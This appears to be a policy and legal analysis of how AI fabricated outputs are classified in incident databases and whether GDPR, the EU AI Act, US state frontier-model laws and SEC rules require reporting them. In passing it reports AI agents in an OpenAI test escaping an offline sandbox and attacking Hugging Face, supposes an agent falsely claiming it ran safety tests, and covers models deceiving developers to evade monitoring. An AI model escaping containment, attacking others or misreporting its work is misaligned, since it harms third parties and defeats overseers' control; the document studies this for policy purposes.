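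One entry can also represent a large number of people. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which AI systems encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries representing two harms for 2024, and 12 entries representing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms for 2025. Some of the 12 described a single person, but others summarised warnings about whole groups of users, so the sixfold rise in entries is almost useless for estimating the rise in harm.

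A database could avoid much of this confusion by recording the number of people affected separately from the number of events. The entry for react-codeshift would then list one event, 237 repositories with the false command and no known victims.

### Schemes for AI agents

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2026, comes closest to separating an answer from its consequence. One field records the AI's role, and another records whether a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. The registry contains 487 records from 2022 to 2026, after a curator merged 115 duplicates.

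| Role of the AI | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| The AI was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on its output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Someone only elicited an output | 2 | 0 |

By these definitions, the Meta exposure belongs in the third row, with real harm. If the employee had ignored the advice, the record could show the same false reply without the harm. The registry would therefore separate what the agent did from what a person did afterwards, which the OECD's summary combined.

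Cases where someone follows an AI's bad advice and nothing happens rarely become public, while researchers publish many demonstrations of what agents could do, and these seldom harm anyone. The 86 percent therefore doesn't mean that following an AI's advice is more dangerous than letting an agent act. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading any of these figures as failure rates.

Kumar and colleagues describe no field in the registry that records whether an output was false, so accurate advice that exposed the same data would get the same codes. A security team can accept this because it has to close the access either way, but an engineer who wants to reduce confabulation needs the distinction. The registry also accepts only cases with some feature of an agent, such as access to tools or documents, so it would probably exclude Air Canada's chatbot and Schwartz's use of ChatGPT. In 113 of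 the 487 records, the AI's role is flagged as debatable.

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to propose what a security report about an agent should contain. They explain that safety reports usually start from harm caused by a model's failure, including hallucination, whereas security reports assume an attacker and a victim. They concentrate on attacks, and their proposed reports would record the agent's memory, tools, degree of autonomy and the sequence of steps that led to the incident.

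The Meta exposure fits neither kind of report neatly, since it was a security incident with no attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues say their description of the agent could also be used for incidents that the AI itself caused. A log of each step would show whether the agent made up its advice or copied it from an outdated page, which the public databases can't show. But the researchers' form wouldn't by itself separate the false statement from the access that followed.

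Huwyler takes another approach, with a taxonomy of nine kinds of threat, including unreliable outputs, and five kinds of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation. In principle, one could use it to record a hallucination that led to a loss of confidentiality, which describes the Meta exposure well if the advice was a hallucination. However, he links each kind of threat to its likely losses in advance. A database would need to record the actual loss in each case, because an invented password may or may not open a customer's account.

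Security specialists don't yet have an agreed scheme for classifying AI security incidents. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, lists a clear taxonomy among the field's needs, along with standard ways to describe near misses.

### One taxonomy or several

The best argument for a single taxonomy is that people could compare and add up the results. A bank that classifies its incidents by harm can't easily compare them with those of a supplier that classifies by cause. Huwyler argues that security teams and lawyers lack a common language, so companies struggle to estimate what a technical fault might cost. One taxonomy would also be easier to maintain. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most AIID records have only the basic fields, such as the title, date and organisations involved, and that editors fill in the optional taxonomies inconsistently. Sidhu and colleagues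 add that nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database.

Sidhu and colleagues nevertheless defend having several taxonomies. They argue that definitions need to agree, because a definition can determine what a company must do, but that taxonomies address different questions and a repository can use several at once. The AIID hosts more than one on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, as they could with all three cases in the table.

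For fabricated outputs, the argument for several taxonomies is stronger. An engineer fixing Air Canada's chatbot needs to know whether its reply was scripted, while the person arranging refunds needs to know who lost money. A single list of categories would force an editor to discard one of these facts. Empty fields are a serious practical objection, but databases could address it without adding another taxonomy by agreeing to record a few facts for every incident: what the AI stated, whether it was false, who or what acted on it, and what happened next. Researchers could then apply a taxonomy of causes or harms later, and correct a label without finding the original news story again.

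## Which laws require a fabricated output to be reported

Companies have no legal duty to report to public databases, which depend on volunteers and news stories, but other rules require them to report certain events, often within days. The rules most relevant to fabricated outputs are the GDPR, the EU's AI Act, the AI safety laws of three American states, and a disclosure rule for companies listed on American stock markets. Under these rules, the duty to report depends on who saw the data, who suffered harm, what kind of AI system caused it, or how much investors would care, rather than on whether an AI's answer was false.

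### Personal data breaches under the GDPR

Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR apply only to personal data breaches, which involve a failure of security. Article 33 requires the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use the data, to notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The controller doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. It can send missing details later, but it must explain any delay beyond 72 hours. A supplier that handles the data on the controller's behalf only has to tell the controller. The controller must also keep a record of every breach, including those too minor to report.

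Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected about a breach, without undue delay, if it is likely to put them at high risk. The controller doesn't have to do this if outsiders couldn't read the data, for example because of strong encryption, or if the controller has since removed the danger. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

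Suppose an insurer's chatbot invents a password that happens to open a shared staff account with 40,000 claims files. On Monday afternoon, the insurer discovers that a stranger has used it to log in. The insurer then has until Thursday afternoon to tell the authority, and if the files contain medical details, it will very probably have to tell the customers too. If the login records instead show that nobody used the password before the insurer changed it, no stranger saw the files. The insurer then probably has no breach to report, but the event is still a security incident under NIST's definition, which covers potential harm.

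In November 2025 the European Commission proposed easing Article 33 so that controllers would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's term is "serious incident", which means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

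- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to report an incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) in the country where the incident happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms consumers in several countries at once. The first report may be incomplete.

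Under Article 73, the provider also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation until it has informed the authorities. This matters for fabricated answers because the natural reaction is to change the prompt or retrain the model at once. A provider would be wise to save the original version and its logs first.

As of December 2026, the reporting duty in Article 73 does not yet bind anyone in practice. It covers high-risk systems, which are either products (or safety parts of products) that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices, or systems intended for listed uses such as recruitment, education and policing. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the rules that define these systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for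 regulated products. The Omnibus doesn't mention a new date for Article 73 itself, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Article 73 has nothing to cover until those rules apply, because no system is formally high-risk before then. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for the reporting duty on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

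The Omnibus also changes who receives some reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If Google sold a recruitment tool based on Gemini, it would report to the AI Office, while a Spanish firm that built one on Gemini would normally report to a national authority.

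### Whether a false answer can be a serious incident

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission's page *AI Act* (2025) shows that it issued a draft almost eight weeks late. Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft, so it only suggests how regulators may read the law.

The European Commission's draft guidance defines an incident broadly. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour can all count, so an invented statement presumably can too. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) says that an output that contributes to harm through a human decision can still trigger a report, provided that people used the system as intended or in a foreseeable way. Arguing that the AI only gave advice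 would therefore not be a defence under the draft.

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives the draft's example of an incorrect AI analysis that harms a patient only after a clinician acts on it. The example seems to fit NIST's case of the confabulated patient summary, but for AI systems that are medical devices or safety parts of them, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. Harm to the patient's health falls under the separate rules for medical devices. If the hospital used a general writing assistant not sold for medical use, the assistant might not be a high-risk system.

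The outcome that concerns fundamental rights covers the widest range of false statements. Suppose a recruitment tool invents a theft conviction for one applicant. The conviction is inaccurate personal data, and the GDPR's accuracy rule is an obligation under EU law that protects the fundamental right to data protection. On a literal reading, one false conviction is enough to meet the definition. The Act uses the word "serious" for the other kinds of harm, but not for infringements of rights.

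According to Freshfields, the draft guidance adds a threshold that makes only serious violations affecting many people reportable. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. By that standard, the provider could leave a single invented conviction unreported but would probably have to report 300 of them. This reading is more workable, since a company would otherwise have to report every inaccurate sentence about a person. But the threshold isn't in the Act, and a court could reject it.

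Under the draft, the organisation using a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours, and must make the report itself if the provider doesn't answer. This could help with fabricated answers, because the employer using the recruitment tool is more likely than its maker to find out that an applicant has no conviction. Providers that fail to report risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

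### General-purpose models

A separate duty already applies to the companies behind the most capable models. Under Article 55(1)(c), providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty applies however people use the model, so the postponement of the high-risk rules doesn't affect it. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for these companies sets deadlines from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

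In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement.

Article 55 raises the same problem about rights for fabricated answers, but more acutely, because chatbots and search summaries that run on these models make statements about millions of people. On the literal reading, Google might have to report to the AI Office whenever Gemini falsely accused someone in Europe of a crime. The draft guidance's threshold of many people doesn't formally apply, because the guidance covers only Article 73, though Latham & Watkins suggest that companies subject to both duties use it as a reference. Until the AI Office or a court decides, a company could defend either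 reading.

### Critical safety incidents in three American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report a "critical safety incident". All three use the same definition, which has four categories:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
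- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

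California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues write that it gives a developer 15 days to report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's governor announced a 72-hour deadline when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, which takes effect in January 2027.

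An ordinary confabulation falls far outside all four. If a chatbot invents a medicine dose and a patient dies, nobody has stolen the weights and the developer hasn't lost control of the model in any usual sense. Even 60 such deaths might not qualify as a catastrophic risk, because California's definition covers only harm from a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits cyberattacks or violent or financial crimes without meaningful supervision, or escapes human control.

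The fourth category comes closest to covering a fabricated output because it concerns deception. Suppose an AI agent tells its developer that it ran the overnight safety tests when it never started them. The false report weakens a safeguard. But if the agent only produced the sentence that usually ends such a task, it is doubtful whether this was a deceptive technique, and a missing test run may not show any increase in catastrophic risk. The developer would have to settle both questions before it knew whether it had to report.

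### Material incidents at listed companies

Companies listed in the United States use Form 8-K, a public filing, to announce important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 requires them to report cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors. Large companies have had to comply since December 2023 and smaller ones since June 2024.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (Federal Register, 2023) defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence", or a series of related ones, that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's information systems or the information in them.

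The SEC says it generally regards an accident as unauthorised, so an incident doesn't need an intruder. It gives the example of a company that accidentally exposes customer data to people with no right to see it. The company would have to assess whether the incident was material, even without any sign of malicious activity. What happened at Meta was very close to this example.

The definition also covers a series of events, so a company can't treat each event as trivial if they share a cause. If ten employees followed the same bad advice from an AI agent and each exposed a little data, the company would have to consider the ten exposures together. The definition also includes systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so a company that rents a chatbot from a supplier still has the duty.

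A false output could count as a security incident without exposing any data if it damaged a record. An AI bookkeeping tool that overwrote real invoices with invented amounts would threaten the integrity of the company's data. The company might reply that it had authorised the tool to edit invoices, but the SEC's view of accidents suggests this wouldn't be a complete defence. A tool that only displayed a wrong total would leave the invoices intact.

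Most of these events would still not need a filing, because information is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Materiality depends on more than the amount of money involved, since damage to reputation or customer relationships also counts. According to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk*, the company has four business days to file once it decides that an incident is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay, and it can't put off the filing because an investigation is still running. In support of the deadline, the SEC cited figures showing that in 2021 companies took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and another 80 to disclose it.

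The SEC's *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* asks the agency to abolish Item 1.05, but there is no sign that it has done so.

### Six cases under these laws

The table shows how the laws apply to six events from earlier sections. The European law columns show how the law would apply if the people affected lived in the EU, even where the real case happened elsewhere. The AI Act column covers Article 55, which applies now, and Article 73, which will apply later.

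| Event | GDPR Articles 33 and 34 | EU AI Act | State "critical safety incident" | Item 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposed at Meta | Arguable: a breach, but the risk to users is unknown | Arguable: under Article 55, if the agent's model is covered | Absent: no injury, and no deception of the developer | Arguable: fits the definition, but probably not material |
| Installed malicious package | Clear, if it took personal data and put people at risk | Absent, unless serious harm followed | Absent: no injury | Clear, if material |
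| Real phone number given to a stranger | Arguable: depends on where the number came from | Arguable: one person's rights, on a literal reading | Absent: no injury | Absent: one number is not material |
| Invented fare rule | Absent: no personal data exposed | Absent: not high-risk, and a small loss | Absent: no injury | Absent: no system or data at risk |
| False murder accusation | Absent: inaccurate, but no security failure | Arguable: infringes a right, but the draft requires many victims | Absent: no physical injury | Absent: no system or data at risk |
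| Tip to Philadelphia's police | Absent: no personal data exposed | Absent: no serious harm | Absent: no injury, and no deception of the developer | Absent: Anthropic's own data was not at risk |

For Meta, the answer under the GDPR depends on whose data the engineers could open and how sensitive it was, and neither is public. European guidelines let a company consider whether it can trust the people who received the data, such as employees bound by confidentiality. But the Irish decision on Meta's readable passwords shows that a company may have to report even a purely internal exposure. Under the AI Act, the answer depends on which model the agent used, which is also not public. The argument for reporting would be indirect in any case, because the agent only gave the advice and the rights infringed would be the users'.

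Whether the GDPR requires notification depends on how Gemini came to output Fernando's phone number. If Gemini took it from a private customer file, there may have been a breach. If the model generated it or learned it from a public web page, the GDPR requires no notification. Nobody has established which happened. A trigger that depends on the cause is awkward because a company in this position can truthfully say it isn't aware of any breach, and can keep saying so for longer if it investigates less.

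For the malicious package, the missing facts are what the code read and whether it sent anything out. The company that installed the package has to report, not the AI company whose model recommended it. These laws don't normally require the two companies to talk to each other, so the model could keep recommending a package that several customers had already reported to their regulators.

The table lists no reporting duty for the invented fare rule, although the airline's customer lost money and others may have too. Consumer law and negligence law can make the airline pay, but only after somebody complains. The table lists no duty for the Philadelphia tip either, so Anthropic's report to the police seems to have been voluntary under these laws. The White House task force later said that such notification is "not optional", but its statement isn't a statute.

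### Reporting what the public can learn from

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability, so it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online and then attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI explained its part five days later.

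*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the three state laws might not have required OpenAI to report the incident. Nobody was killed or injured, so only the category for deception could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it isn't clear that they hid what they were doing. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to prove, because the damage was limited. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the EU's Act did make the incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

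Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, until somebody has investigated. They argue that reports exist to produce this information, so the duty to report shouldn't depend on already having it. They also point out that if a law covers only mass deaths or enormous damage, the government will hear about those events anyway.

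Under one proposal, reporting would focus on the events most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Good candidates are events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. The proposal would cover a wide range of events because the reports would be short, and would limit more burdensome disclosures to narrow categories. Regulators could adjust the list, since a kind of event that is surprising today may no longer be informative once people understand it.

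The proposal applies to frontier developers and does not specifically cover hallucination, but it would change some answers in the table. The Philadelphia tip would be a strong candidate for reporting, because a model sent a false statement to a murder inquiry and its developer took 72 days to notice. The first confirmed theft of data through an invented package name would also be worth reporting, because there is still little evidence that criminals have profited from such names, but the hundredth would matter much less. An invented fare rule would not normally qualify, because it is already well known that chatbots make up policies.

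A false accusation is harder to classify. A regulator would learn very little from the first false claim that James Keene had been sentenced to life. Keene alleges that the claim appeared again a year after Google apologised for it. If so, that would suggest the company's fix hadn't worked, which is new information about a safeguard. The proposal would therefore cover the repetition, but the AI Act's draft guidance probably wouldn't, because its criterion is the number of victims.

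The word "unexpected" is the weak point, because the company is best placed to say what it expected. Several AI companies already exclude problems from their security programmes on the grounds that the model is behaving as expected. A developer could use the same argument to avoid reporting any confabulation. Arnold and Llerena's category of safety and security failures would close part of this gap, and a regulator with rule-making power could specify which events must be reported.

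### The costs of reporting too much

The SEC had a similar debate in 2023. Many companies and trade groups asked it to replace "jeopardizes" with a phrase such as "adversely affects", so that the definition would exclude incidents with only the potential for harm. Some also warned that the rule would lead to over-reporting. The SEC kept the broad wording and relied on the materiality requirement to filter out minor events.

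Five months after large companies had to start complying with Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the SEC's director of corporation finance, Gerding (2024), urged companies to use a different item, such as Item 8.01, for incidents they hadn't found to be material. According to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Item 1.05 Is for Cybersecurity Incidents*, he was concerned that investors might misjudge how serious an incident was, and that many minor reports could make the important ones less useful. He still encouraged companies to disclose the other incidents voluntarily.

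False AI answers would produce far more reports than breaches do. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator received 5,000 a month and each took an official half an hour to read. Reading them would take 2,500 hours a month, or about 16 full-time staff. If ten described a new danger, officials would spend 250 hours reading for each one, and by the end of the month they might well be reading less carefully. The maintainers of curl had much the same experience with reports of invented software flaws. Sidhu and colleagues describe a related burden inside companies, where people have to check large numbers of automatic alerts, and expect that balancing sensitivity against workload will get harder as AI systems grow.

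A single report is also a weak signal, as the phone number shows. Reports become informative when someone can compare them and notice, for example, that several strangers received the same number from two different chatbots. A regulator that files each report separately would bear most of the burden and get little of the benefit.

The most serious drawback of a reporting duty may be that it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. The GDPR's 72 hours and Article 73's 15 days both run from when a company becomes aware of the incident. A company that searches its saved chats for false refund rules will find some and then have something to report or compensate, while a competitor that never searches can truthfully say it knows of none. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty applies only to what a risk assessment finds, and nothing requires the assessment to be thorough, a company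 does best to carry out a poor one or skip it. They add that companies that volunteer information now attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

They propose minimum standards for the assessments, periodic reports, and permission to combine and anonymise cases. If writing a full report would interfere with stopping the harm, a short notice would come first. The Commission's template for general-purpose models also offers some protection, since act legal notes that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That protection is probably limited, because a customer's lawyer could still use the facts in the report.

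For ordinary false answers, periodic counts look much better than individual notices. A large airline could report each quarter how many chats it sampled, how many contained a false statement about refunds, and how many customers lost money. The report has to include the number sampled, because a small sample can easily miss a high error rate. Forty false answers in 10,000 chats is a reassuringly low rate. But a chatbot that is wrong one time in 20 would, more often than not, give no false answers in a sample of ten chats.
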